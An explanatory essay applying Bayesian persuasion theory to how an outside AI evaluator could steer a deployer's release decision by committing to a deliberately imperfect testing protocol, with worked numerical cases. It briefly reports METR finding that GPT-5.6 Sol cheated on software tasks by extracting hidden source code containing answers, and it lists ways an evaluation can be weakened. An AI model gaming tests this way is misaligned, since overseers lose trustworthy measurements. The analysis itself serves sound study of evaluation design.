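# Can an AI evaluator steer a deployment decision by committing to its evaluation protocol? The Bayesian persuasion model and its limits

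## The evaluator, the deployer and the terms of the problem

Bayesian persuasion is a theory in economics about influence through information. A sender wants a receiver to take a certain action. The sender can only choose a test, commit to a way of reporting the outcome, and let the receiver draw whatever conclusions the evidence supports. It cannot order, pay or fool the receiver. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow popularised the theory in 2011. Their central result is that the sender can often still move the decision in its favour, even when the receiver reasons without error and knows exactly what the sender wants.

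An outside organisation that tests AI models before release is in a similar position. This organisation, the evaluator, reports its results to a deployer, who decides whether to release or adopt the model. If the two want different things, the evaluator has a motive to shape its testing to get the decision it prefers. Whether it can do so by committing to a protocol in advance depends on assumptions that economists dispute and that AI testing may or may not satisfy.

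### Who decided what in one recent release

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes three weeks of such work. SecureBio, an independent evaluator that studies how AI could help someone misuse biology, got access to OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 26 October 2026. It sent preliminary findings on 30 October and its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

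The most important finding came from a benchmark in which an AI agent tries to get past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. OpenAI had supplied one variant with its biological classifiers (separate filters around the model) switched off, so that SecureBio could see what the model would refuse without them. This variant refused 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the drop, OpenAI sent an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused every request from the start, so the gap was in a backup layer of protection.

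SecureBio chose its own methods, but OpenAI made the decisions about the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card, the safety document that OpenAI publishes with a model. In it, OpenAI reports that it determined the model meets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities and its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it deployed the model with stronger safeguards. SecureBio's finding plainly led to a repair, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a worse finding would have stopped the release.

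This division of labour is normal. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as additional evidence that helps inform deployment decisions, which falls short of a veto. Governments also mostly leave the decision to the companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models, the most capable ones, for three years, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) disclaims any attempt to mandate requirements for developers. The White House framework for such tests is voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

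The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and colleagues published in November 2026, reviewed 449 evaluation reports and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, it found no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. Companies may have acted on some of them without saying so, so 86% is an upper bound on how often they did nothing. Still, an evaluator without formal power can influence a release only by changing what the deployer believes, which is the channel the Bayesian persuasion model describes.

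### Why the evaluator may want a different outcome

People who expect evaluators to lean towards approval usually point to money. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and says that no payment depends on the results. That rules out payment for favourable results, but an evaluator may still want to be invited back. Brundage and colleagues also note that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that rely on non-public information.

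If the developer is also the deployer and would itself suffer from an unsafe release, an overly favourable report does it a disservice. The evaluator's lean towards approval makes most sense where one party pays for the evaluation and another decides on deployment, as when a developer hires the evaluator and a hospital, a bank or a government agency reads the report and chooses whether to adopt the model. Something similar can happen inside a single company if the product team arranges the test and a safety committee decides on the release.

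An evaluator can lean towards caution without a financial motive. If its mission is to prevent catastrophic misuse, it loses no revenue when a model is not released, but it faces serious blame if it clears a model that later does harm. It may therefore want the deployer to hold back in situations where the deployer, who also counts the benefits of release, would go ahead. A safety mission does not prove that an evaluator has this preference. SecureBio has such a mission, yet it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed mixed changes and no distinct step up in biological capability, a finding that an organisation determined to block the release would be unlikely to emphasise.

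The basic theory takes both leanings to the extreme. An *approval-leaning* evaluator wants the model released whether or not it is safe, and a *caution-leaning* evaluator wants the deployer to hold it back either way. Real evaluators presumably also care about being right. The extreme version is worth studying because influence is hardest there. The deployer knows that the evaluator would give the same advice in every situation if it could.

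### States, protocols and Bayes' rule

The *state* is the fact that matters for the decision. In the simplest version there are two states, "safe" and "unsafe". Neither the evaluator nor the deployer knows the state for certain at the outset, which is why the evaluator tests. The *prior* is the probability of a state before any report, and the *posterior* is its probability after one. The basic theory assumes a *common prior*, meaning that the evaluator and deployer start with the same probabilities.

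A *report* is what the deployer receives, for instance "clear" or "flag". A *protocol* is a test together with a rule for reporting its result. The mathematics uses only the probability of each report in each state. If a protocol flags 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, those two numbers are all the mathematics needs, however many benchmarks and experts the protocol involves.

The reporting rule has to be part of the definition, because the same test runs can support different reports. METR (2026), another independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR disclosed that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. An evaluator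 that wanted a particular result could instead look at the runs first and then choose the treatment that produced it.

*Commitment* removes that freedom. The evaluator fixes the protocol before testing, the deployer knows the protocol, and the evaluator cannot depart from it afterwards, even if it dislikes the result.

A deployer that knows the protocol can work out what each report is worth. Bayes' rule gives the posterior after a flag:

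P(unsafe | flag) = P(flag | unsafe) × P(unsafe) / P(flag)

Suppose the prior probability of "unsafe" is 0.3 and the evaluator uses the protocol just mentioned. Of 1,000 such models, 300 are unsafe, and the protocol flags 240 of them and clears 60. Of the 700 safe models, it flags 70 and clears 630. So 240 of the 310 flagged models are unsafe, and the posterior probability of "unsafe" after a flag is 240/310, or about 0.77. Of the 690 cleared models, 60 are unsafe, so the posterior after a "clear" is 60/690, or about 0.09.

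Weighting these two posteriors by how often they occur gives 0.31 × 0.77 + 0.69 × 0.09, which equals the prior of 0.3, apart from rounding. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, proves that any rational receiver's average posterior must equal its prior. If the deployer expected a report to make it more optimistic on average, it should already be more optimistic now. So no protocol can make a rational deployer more optimistic about AI models on average. But the evaluator cares about the decision, and a small change in belief can change the decision if the belief crosses the deployer's threshold for deploying.

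### Two cases with numbers

The deployer's payoffs fix where the line is. Let releasing a safe model be worth +1 to the deployer, releasing an unsafe one −4, and holding back 0. If the deployer thinks the model is unsafe with probability *q*, release is worth

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−4) = 1 − 5*q*

on average. This is positive as long as *q* is below 0.2, and at exactly 0.2 the deployer is indifferent. So the *deployment threshold* is 0.2. More generally, if an unsafe release costs *L* times what a safe one brings in, the threshold is 1/(1 + *L*), and a deployer that puts the cost at 99 would refuse to release at anything above a 1% risk.

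In Case A the prior probability of "unsafe" is 0.3 and the evaluator favors approval. In Case B the prior is 0.1 and the evaluator favors caution. All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real model, and real losses may be far larger than four times the gain. Two useful benchmarks for what follows are what the deployer does with no report and what it does after a perfect test, which always reveals the state.

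| | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior probability of "unsafe" | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| What the evaluator wants | Release | Holding back |
| Decision with no report | Hold back | Release |
| Deployer's average payoff with no report | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chance of release with a perfect test | 70% | 90% |
| Deployer's average payoff with a perfect test | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Without a report, the deployer in both cases does the opposite of what the evaluator wants. The Case A deployer faces a risk of 0.3, which is above its threshold, so it never releases. The Case B deployer faces a risk of 0.1 and always releases. Both evaluators therefore benefit from a perfect test, which raises the chance of release from zero to 70% in Case A and the chance that the deployer holds back from zero to 10% in Case B.

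In Case A, the imperfect protocol from the previous section leads the deployer to release after a "clear", since 0.09 is under the threshold, and to hold back after a flag. The deployer then releases 69% of the time, and its average payoff is 0.63 − 4 × 0.06 = 0.39, more than with no information and less than with perfect information. The approval-leaning evaluator does slightly worse with this protocol than with a perfect test, so it would have no reason to pick it. The central question in the theory of commitment is whether some other imperfect protocol would serve the evaluator better than a perfect test.

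### Cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and commitment

How much a report can achieve depends on what stops the evaluator from reporting whatever suits it. With *cheap talk*, nothing does. Every report is equally easy to make, nobody can check it, and it binds nobody. A sender who always wants the same action cannot persuade anyone this way, as Little shows. If the word "safe" led to release, the Case A evaluator would use it for every model, so the word would carry no information and the deployer would go on holding back. With *verifiable disclosure*, the evaluator can withhold a result but cannot forge one. A deployer that knows a test took place can then draw conclusions from silence, because an approval-leaning evaluator would have shown a good result. Even mediocre results therefore tend to be disclosed, because the evaluator fears that silence would look worse. Under *commitment*, the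 evaluator binds itself to a protocol before it knows the result. It may choose a protocol that clears some unsafe models, but this deceives nobody, since the deployer knows how often that happens and discounts a "clear" accordingly.

The theory assumes that the promise holds. Little, who surveys the use of these theories in political science, doubts that commitment explains much about campaigns, partisan media or lobbying, where speakers can seldom bind themselves. A similar doubt came up early in discussions of AI, when Tadepalli (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion?*, asked on the forum LessWrong whether the theory could help people learn from a persuasive AI that was itself the sender. Eric Neyman replied that people choose an AI's reward function and could penalise it for holding information back. Neyman thought it was harder to get the AI to tell the truth, which the theory takes for granted.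 The point about rewards is weaker when the sender is an outside organisation whose aims the deployer did not design, but the point about truthfulness applies equally to evaluators.

There are four competing views of what an evaluator can achieve. The first, which follows Kamenica and Gentzkow, is that an evaluator that commits to a well-chosen protocol gets its preferred decision more often than it would with a perfect test. Critics who doubt that the commitment is binding reply that an evaluator able to edit its report after seeing the result loses this influence, because a rational deployer expects the editing. Others argue that an evaluator that can test in private and then choose what to make official destroys its own influence, even if it never falsifies a result. The fourth view is that the deployer should be the one to commit, by announcing in advance what evidence it will require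 for a release.

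## The case that a committed evaluator can steer the deployer

With a perfect test, the approval-leaning evaluator in Case A gets its release 70% of the time. A well-chosen imperfect protocol raises this to 87.5%, and the deployer follows the advice knowing exactly how the protocol works and why the evaluator chose it. The general result behind this number comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which introduces it with a courtroom example.

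### The prosecutor and the judge

A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict (convicting the guilty or acquitting the innocent) and 0 otherwise, so she convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. Both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor designs the investigation, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness, and the law requires him to report its full outcome.

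The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of the time if the investigation always uncovers the truth. The prosecutor's best investigation is less accurate. It incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 1,000 defendants, that is all 300 who are guilty and 300 of the 700 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is therefore exactly as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the judge convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

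The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, and she discounts the evidence correctly. The prosecutor still gains because her verdict switches when her belief in guilt reaches 0.5. Evidence of innocence doesn't hurt him, since she would have acquitted anyway. Evidence of guilt helps him only if it raises her belief to 0.5, and anything stronger is wasted. A perfect investigation raises her belief to 1 in every guilty case, while the prosecutor's raises it only to 0.5 but does so for twice as many defendants.

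In *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, Kamenica (2019) describes a game in which the sender publicly chooses its test before chance determines the state. The sender therefore knows no more than the receiver when it chooses, so its choice reveals nothing about the state. An AI model already exists when the evaluator picks a protocol, but the same reasoning applies as long as the evaluator has no private knowledge of whether the model is safe.

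### Which beliefs a protocol can produce

A rational receiver's posteriors must average to the prior, weighted by their probabilities. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors that meets this condition *Bayes plausible*. After the prosecutor's investigation, the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6, so the average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which equals the prior.

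They also prove the converse, which makes the theory usable: for every Bayes-plausible set of posteriors there is a protocol that produces it. So the sender can start by choosing the beliefs it would like the receiver to hold, subject only to the average, and work out the protocol afterwards. The recipe is Bayes' rule turned around:

P(report | state) = P(state | report) × P(report) / P(state)

For the innocent defendants this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, the share that the investigation incriminates.

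### Why a recommendation is enough

An evaluator could report a score, a grade, a long document or all three. To find out how much influence it can have, we only need to consider protocols with two reports, "release" and "hold back".

Suppose a protocol awards grades from A to D, and the deployer releases after an A or a B. The evaluator could instead merge A and B into a single report, "release", and C and D into "hold back". Releasing was the deployer's best choice after either an A or a B, so it is still the best choice when the deployer knows only that the grade was one of the two. The deployer makes the same decision about every model as before, and the evaluator does equally well. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove this for any number of states and actions. Economists call this kind of argument the revelation principle.

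The merged report gives the deployer less information, but this makes no difference here because the deployer has only one decision to make and no information of its own. The choice between scores and pass/fail reports matters in more complex settings.

### The evaluator's problem as a linear program

Once every report is a recommendation, the only restriction on the evaluator is that a deployer who receives a recommendation must do at least as well by following it as by doing anything else. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, call this restriction *obedience*, and the condition is an *obedience constraint*.

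Let *s* be the probability that the protocol recommends release when the model is safe, *u* the probability that it recommends release when the model is unsafe, and *p* the prior probability of "unsafe". With the deployer's payoffs as before (+1 for a safe release, −4 for an unsafe one), the two obedience constraints are:

- For "release": (1 − *p*) × *s* − 4 × *p* × *u* ≥ 0
- For "hold back": (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*) − 4 × *p* × (1 − *u*) ≤ 0

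Each left-hand side is what the deployer would earn by releasing whenever it receives that recommendation. This must be at least zero if the recommendation is to release and at most zero if it is to hold back. Strictly, the deployer should use its posterior, which has the probability of the recommendation in the denominator. Bergemann and Morris multiply through by that probability, which makes the constraints linear in *s* and *u*.

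The evaluator's aim is linear too. An approval-leaning evaluator maximises the chance of release, (1 − *p*) × *s* + *p* × *u*. A caution-leaning one maximises the chance that the deployer holds back, (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*) + *p* × (1 − *u*). Either problem is a linear program, so some corner of the permitted region is always optimal. Standard software can solve linear programs, and this one has only two unknowns, so it can also be solved by hand.

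*Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) applies the method to a bank regulator, whose position is close to an AI evaluator's. The regulator designs a stress test and wants depositors to leave their money in the bank, which is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. A depositor who stays loses 1 if the bank is insolvent and gains *y*, a number below 1, if it is solvent. A depositor who runs gets 0. The regulator's best test always passes a solvent bank and passes an insolvent one with probability *y*, and depositors stay when the bank passes. If *y* is 0.9, depositors stay 95% of the time, although half of such banks are insolvent.

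### Case A: an evaluator that wants release

In Case A, *p* is 0.3, and the constraint for "release" becomes

0.7 × *s* − 1.2 × *u* ≥ 0, or *u* ≤ (7/12) × *s*.

The constraint for "hold back" holds automatically whenever this one does. So the permitted protocols form a triangle if *s* runs along the horizontal axis and *u* along the vertical one. Its corners are:

- *s* = 0, *u* = 0. The protocol never recommends release, which amounts to no report. The chance of release is 0.
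- *s* = 1, *u* = 0. This is the perfect test, and the chance of release is 70%.
- *s* = 1, *u* = 7/12. The chance of release is 0.7 + 0.3 × 7/12 = 0.875.

The evaluator does best at the last corner, where the protocol clears every safe model and 7/12 of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it clears 700 safe and 175 unsafe ones and flags the remaining 125. The probability that a cleared model is unsafe is then 175/875, which is exactly the deployment threshold of 0.2.

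The number is 175 because each safe release adds 1 to the deployer's payoff and each unsafe release subtracts 4, so every four safe models in the "clear" pile can offset one unsafe model. The 700 safe models can therefore offset 175 unsafe ones. The evaluator should never flag a safe model, since that loses one release and leaves room for fewer unsafe ones. The imperfect protocol from the previous section did worse because it flagged some safe models and left the deployer at a risk of 0.09 after a "clear", when the deployer would have accepted 0.2.

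A test that never raises a false alarm but catches no more than 5/12 of the unsafe models has the same effect as tossing a coin to decide which unsafe models to pass. An evaluator can weaken a test by spending fewer hours on it, trying less skilfully to draw out dangerous behaviour, setting an easier pass mark, or changing rules such as how cheating is treated, on which METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended. To commit to a protocol, the evaluator must settle all of these choices before testing.

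All 125 flagged models are unsafe, while a pass makes the deployer only just confident enough to deploy. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, in general, a receiver who takes the sender's least-preferred action is certain that it is the right one. They compare the sender to a car salesman who tells some customers that a car is not for them, which makes the others more willing to buy.

### Case B: an evaluator that wants the model held back

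In Case B, *p* is 0.1, and the evaluator has to make "hold back" worth following:

0.9 × (1 − *s*) − 0.4 × (1 − *u*) ≤ 0, or (1 − *s*) ≤ (4/9) × (1 − *u*).

Here 1 − *s* is the share of safe models the protocol flags, and 1 − *u* is the share of unsafe ones. Flagging more unsafe models helps the evaluator directly and also loosens the constraint, so the evaluator flags all of them. It can then also flag up to 4/9 of the safe models. At that limit, the deployer holds back with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.5. A flagged model is then unsafe with probability 0.1/0.5, again exactly 0.2. The other constraint holds because every model the protocol clears is safe.

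So the deployer holds back half of all models, although only a tenth are unsafe. In practice this protocol would be an oversensitive test that flags every unsafe model and 44% of safe ones.

The outcomes for 1,000 models show how differently the two evaluators' protocols go wrong:

| | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe models released | 700 | 500 |
| Safe models held back | 0 | 400 |
| Unsafe models released | 175 | 0 |
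| Unsafe models held back | 125 | 100 |

### How the size of the loss changes the result

Both solutions are instances of a formula that *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2020) gives for any problem with two states and two actions. The receiver takes the sender's preferred action with a probability equal to the prior of the favourable state divided by the lowest belief in that state at which the receiver will take that action. In Case A the favourable state is "safe", and the probability is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. In Case B the favourable state is "unsafe", and the probability is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

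If the deployer loses *L* times as much from an unsafe release as it gains from a safe one, the formula gives an approval-leaning evaluator a release rate of the share of safe models times (1 + *L*)/*L*. That rate is 25% higher than with the perfect test when *L* is 4, but only 1% higher when *L* is 99. With *L* at 99, the release rate in Case A would rise from 70% with the perfect test to 70.7%, and the protocol could clear only about 2.4% of the unsafe models.

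A high *L*, meaning that the deployer fears a catastrophe, makes it harder for an evaluator to persuade the deployer to release but easier to persuade it to hold back. A caution-leaning evaluator can get the deployer to hold back a share of models equal to the share that are unsafe times (1 + *L*), up to the point where the deployer holds back everything. In Case B, that multiplier is 5. If *L* is 99 and one model in 200 is unsafe, the deployer would release every model if it had no report, but this evaluator could get it to hold back half of them.

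### Reading the answer off a graph

Kamenica and Gentzkow's own method is geometric. It plots the evaluator's payoff against the deployer's probability of "unsafe", which runs from 0 to 1. In Case A the payoff is 1 if the deployer releases and 0 if it holds back, so the graph is at height 1 for beliefs from 0 to 0.2 and drops to 0 for every belief above 0.2. At the prior of 0.3, the evaluator gets 0 without a report.

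A protocol with two reports corresponds to two points on this graph, one for each posterior. The evaluator's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining these points. This is because the posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of their reports, must average to the prior, and the same weights apply to the payoffs. For the perfect test, the points are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the line between them has a height of 0.7 at the prior of 0.3.

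The evaluator wants the highest such line. A string stretched tightly over the top of the step, with its ends fixed at the beliefs 0 and 1, runs flat at height 1 as far as 0.2 and then straight down to (1, 0). At a belief of 0.3, its height is 0.875. This curve is the *concave closure* of the payoff graph, the lowest curve that never dips below the graph and never bends upwards. Its height at the prior is the *commitment payoff*, the most the evaluator can obtain with complete commitment.

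The string touches the graph on either side of the prior at the best protocol's posteriors, here 0.2 and 1. The prior lies one eighth of the way from 0.2 to 1, so the protocol flags one eighth of the models, which matches the 125 flagged in 1,000. In Case B, the graph instead steps up from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.2. The string rises from the origin to (0.2, 1) and is flat from there, and its height at the prior of 0.1 is 0.5.

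The method is older than the theory of persuasion. According to Kamenica, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed it in the 1960s for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which worried that American behaviour in a series of arms talks might reveal the nature of the US arsenal to the Soviets. For decades, researchers used it mainly to study repeated games. Its main limitation is that the graph is hard to draw for more than three states, so a linear program is more convenient in those cases.

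### What the deployer gains from the evaluator

The evaluator's test leaves the deployer no better off in either case. In Case A, the deployer gains 700 from 700 safe releases and loses 700 from 175 unsafe ones, so its average payoff is 0, the same as if it had held every model back. In Case B, it gains 500 from 1,000 models, an average of 0.5, the same as if it had released them all. A perfect test would have given it an average of 0.7 in Case A and 0.9 in Case B.

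The deployer gains nothing from the report because of the posteriors the evaluator chooses. After the recommendation the evaluator prefers to give, the deployer is indifferent between following it and keeping its default, the decision it would have made without the report. After the other recommendation, it keeps its default, so the report never leads it to a decision it strictly prefers to that default. Che and colleagues write that the receiver, here the deployer, "enjoys no rents from persuasion".

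The deployer is also never worse off, since a rational deployer can always ignore a report. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that receivers who systematically lose from persuasion are probably not fully rational. But the calculation covers only the deployer's own gains and losses. Without a report, the Case A deployer releases no unsafe models, and with the evaluator's protocol it releases 175 in 1,000. If those models harm people whose losses the deployer does not count, those people are worse off than if nobody had tested anything.

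The deployer gains nothing partly because it has only one question to answer. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a receiver who has to guess the answers to several yes/no questions and an AI sender that wants as many "yes" guesses as possible. If the questions are independent, the receiver again does no better than with its prior. If they are correlated, the sender may be unable to push every question to its limit at once, and the receiver can gain, but by no more than the amount by which the sender falls short. In one example with six questions, the receiver gets 39/31 of its prior payoff, or about 26% more, and the paper proves that the gain never exceeds 50%. A deployer that learns about several related risks from one evaluator might benefit in a similar way.

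In this model, the deployer cannot get a better test from an evaluator like the one in Case A by threatening to refuse any "clear" until the evaluator adopts one. Once a "clear" has arrived, refusing it gains the deployer nothing. The threat would work only if the deployer could commit to it in advance, and only the evaluator can commit.

### When persuasion gains nothing

An evaluator gains nothing by reporting if the deployer already does what the evaluator wants. If the Case A evaluator faced Case B's prior of 0.1, the deployer would release every model without a report, and a perfect test would reduce the release rate to 90%. The evaluator would therefore choose either not to test or to use a test that could never change the decision. On the graph, the prior lies under the flat part of the string, where the string and the step coincide.

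Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, in general, the sender gains nothing from persuasion unless there is some belief it would want to share with the receiver if it held that belief itself. If there is such a belief, the sender gains as long as the receiver is not already indifferent between actions at the prior. With a finite number of possible actions, the receiver is indifferent only at exceptional priors. So for a choice like release or hold back, a default that the evaluator dislikes is almost always enough for it to gain from persuasion.

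The room to steer can disappear if the receiver adjusts its action smoothly instead of switching at a threshold. In one of their examples, a lobbying group can commission a study for a politician, who chooses a policy anywhere on a scale and wants it to match the facts. The group's ideal policy is a weighted average of what the facts call for and a fixed extreme position. The group does best with a study that reveals everything if the facts have more than half the weight, and with no study if they have less than half. A slanted study is never its only best choice, because there is no threshold for the study to push the politician's belief just past.

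The less risk the deployer tolerates, the less an approval-leaning evaluator gains over using a perfect test, and it gains nothing if the deployer accepts no risk. Information the deployer gets elsewhere also limits the evaluator. Bergemann and Morris show that the better informed the receiver is at the outset, the fewer outcomes the sender can bring about, until a fully informed receiver takes the right action regardless of what the sender does.

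### A deployer that is exactly indifferent

The best protocols in both cases leave the deployer at a risk of exactly 0.2, where it is indifferent between releasing and holding back. The solution assumes that the deployer then follows the evaluator's recommendation. If it held back instead, the release rate in Case A would fall from 87.5% to zero, so the result looks fragile.

The evaluator can make the deployer strictly prefer to release while barely lowering the release rate. If it clears 174 unsafe models in 1,000 instead of 175, the risk after a "clear" falls to 174/874, just under 0.2, and the release rate is 87.4%. With a smaller reduction, the evaluator can get as close to 87.5% as it likes, whatever the deployer does when indifferent. This is also why game theorists expect the deployer to release at exactly 0.2. If it didn't, the evaluator would have no best protocol, because it could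 always raise the release rate slightly by moving closer to the limit.

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) show in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* that, with finitely many states or actions, the sender gets its full commitment payoff in every equilibrium if each action that is ever best for the receiver is the only best action at some belief. The deployer's problem meets this condition because release is the only best action when the deployer is certain the model is safe, and holding back is the only best action when it is certain the model is unsafe. When both states and actions are finite, the condition fails only for exceptional payoffs, and a tiny change to those payoffs would make it hold.

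They also construct a case in which ties do matter. A judge can sentence a guilty defendant to life in prison or to death and considers the two equivalent. The prosecutor prefers a life sentence to an acquittal and an acquittal to a death sentence, with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1. The prior probability of guilt is 0.25. Under the standard solution, the judge convicts half of all defendants, which gives the prosecutor an average payoff of 0.5 if she picks life but −0.5 if she picks death. The prosecutor does best to reveal nothing if the judge resolves ties against him. An evaluator could face a similar problem if the deployer considered two ways of releasing a model equally good and the evaluator found one of them unacceptable.

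Lipnowski and colleagues show that the same condition protects a sender from small enough doubts about its commitment, provided the sender's aims do not depend on the state. A more practical danger is that the evaluator may not know the deployer's threshold. If the true threshold is 0.19 and the evaluator aims for 0.2, the deployer holds back every model. Kamenica and Gentzkow's method can handle this uncertainty by averaging the evaluator's payoff over the thresholds the deployer might have. Averaging turns the step in the payoff into a smoother curve, and the best protocol no longer has to leave the deployer exactly indifferent.

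### The defence of the commitment assumption

Once the results are in, the Case A evaluator would rather clear the 125 models that its protocol flags. Kamenica and Gentzkow accept that it is a strong assumption that the evaluator will flag them anyway, but argue that the assumption is weaker than it first appears.

The sender does not need a test that reveals the whole truth, because the state can be redefined as the result of the best test available. For an AI evaluator, "unsafe" would then mean "would fail the most thorough evaluation that anyone can currently run", and the deployer's payoffs would be averages over whatever that evaluation cannot detect. The sender also does not have to promise to stop investigating, because under the best protocol it never wants to show the receiver more evidence. After a "clear" in Case A, the deployer is already releasing the model, so more evidence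 could not help the sender and might reverse that decision. After a flag, the deployer is already certain that the model is unsafe, so more evidence would not change its belief.

The sender can even keep the right to stay silent. In Kamenica and Gentzkow (2010), *Bayesian Persuasion Web Appendix*, the sender chooses a test publicly, sees the result privately and may withhold all or part of it, but cannot forge it. The possible outcomes are the same as with full commitment, provided the receiver has a unique best action at every belief. In Case A, a deployer that knew of the test and received no result would suspect a flag. This result still requires that the receiver knows which test the sender ran and that the results are genuine. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, also drop the assumption that the test is public, and find that a sender with unforgeable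 results can still reach the commitment payoff in some equilibrium.

Kamenica and Gentzkow then list settings in which they consider commitment realistic, including some where the law imposes it. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that a prosecutor who withholds material evidence favourable to the accused violates due process, and a prosecutor who wants convictions will volunteer the evidence against the accused anyway. This fits the example well, but Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if an unexpected witness comes forward, the prosecutor must disclose that testimony too, so he no longer controls all the information that reaches the judge.

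In other settings, the commitment comes from a fixed procedure. Companies decide in advance what information they will gather for performance reviews, academic departments do the same for tenure reviews, and contracts or reputation hold them to it. A school may know each student's ability exactly and still commit to coarse grades. Kamenica adds that the school can even see the students before it sets its grading policy, as long as the policy is public and there are enough students that the overall distribution of ability is predictable. An evaluator that applies one published procedure to many models resembles such a school, but one that designs a new protocol for each release is less protected if it already knows something about the model when it chooses the protocol.

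The authors call medical research an especially clear example. Major biomedical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers entered it in a public registry before enrolling the first patient, and companies must submit the design of drug trials to the US Food and Drug Administration in advance. Under the rules, departing from the design invalidates the study, though how closely researchers follow the rules is an empirical question. In the simplest settings, the receiver sees the test directly, as when a soft-drink maker holds a public taste test or a software company offers a trial version.

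Their example of tobacco companies that commission outside studies on smoking is less convincing. The authors reason that such companies may find it costly to suppress or distort the results afterwards. But later in the paper they observe that industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry, which their lobbying example does not predict. One possible explanation they offer is that lobbyists cannot commit to leaving the results alone, so commissioning a study in public evidently does not guarantee commitment.

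### An upper bound on influence

Kamenica and Gentzkow's last argument holds whether or not anyone can commit. They prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more than the commitment payoff. The proof covers cheap talk, disclosure of verifiable facts, costly signals and games in which the sender is penalized for lying.

By committing, the sender can imitate any such game with a protocol that recommends each action in each state as often as the receiver ends up taking it in that game. The receiver will follow these recommendations because it found each action best given what it had learned in the original game. The sender therefore gets the same result by committing, and may find a protocol that gives it a better one.

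Bergemann and Morris interpret the bound more broadly. They call commitment a "useful benchmark" even where it is doubtful, and note that an analyst can solve the sender's problem without believing that a sender exists. The triangle in Case A contains every pattern of releases that could result from any information reaching a rational deployer with a prior of 0.3, whether an evaluator designed it, leaked it or produced it by accident. If deployers in Case A released more than 87.5% of models on average, they would have to be misreading the evidence or starting from a different prior.

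## How far the influence reaches when tests and interests are richer

In Cases A and B, each evaluator wants the same decision in every state, and the deployer has no tests of its own and needs to know only whether a model is safe. Most real evaluations differ on all of these points. This section keeps commitment and the common prior but varies the evaluator's aims, the form of its report and the deployer's other sources of information.

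### An evaluator that wants the right models released

Suppose the evaluator gains 1 from a safe release and loses 1 from an unsafe one, while the deployer still gains 1 and loses 4. If the risk that the model is unsafe is 0.3, the evaluator would release it and the deployer would not. Yet the evaluator's best protocol is a perfect test, because the deployer would then release every safe model and hold back every unsafe one, which is what the evaluator would do. The same is true if the deployer's loss is 99. As Bergemann and Morris note, a sender who shares the interests of a single receiver always does best by revealing everything.

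Dworczak and Kolotilin (2019), in *The Persuasion Duality*, derive a simple check for when full disclosure is optimal. It is optimal if and only if, at every belief the deployer might hold, the evaluator does at least as well on average when the deployer learns the state before acting as when the deployer acts on that belief alone. The evaluator just described meets this condition because, at a risk of *q*, its average payoff is 1 − *q* if the deployer learns the state first and 1 − 2*q* or 0 if the deployer acts on the belief. Full disclosure is not optimal for the Case A evaluator, whose payoff at a risk of 0.2 is 1 if the deployer acts on the belief but averages 0.8 if the deployer learns the state first.

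A small stake in being right does not move an evaluator from one group to the other. Suppose the Case A evaluator gets 1 from a safe release and *b* from an unsafe one, so the linear program's objective becomes 0.7 × *s* + 0.3 × *b* × *u*. As long as *b* is positive, each extra unsafe release raises the objective, and the best protocol still clears 7/12 of the unsafe models. An evaluator that gets a tenth as much from an unsafe release as from a safe one therefore chooses the same protocol as one that doesn't care about safety. Once *b* is negative, the evaluator switches to the perfect test. A penalty for clearing unsafe models therefore doesn't change the protocol unless it outweighs what the evaluator gains from the release.

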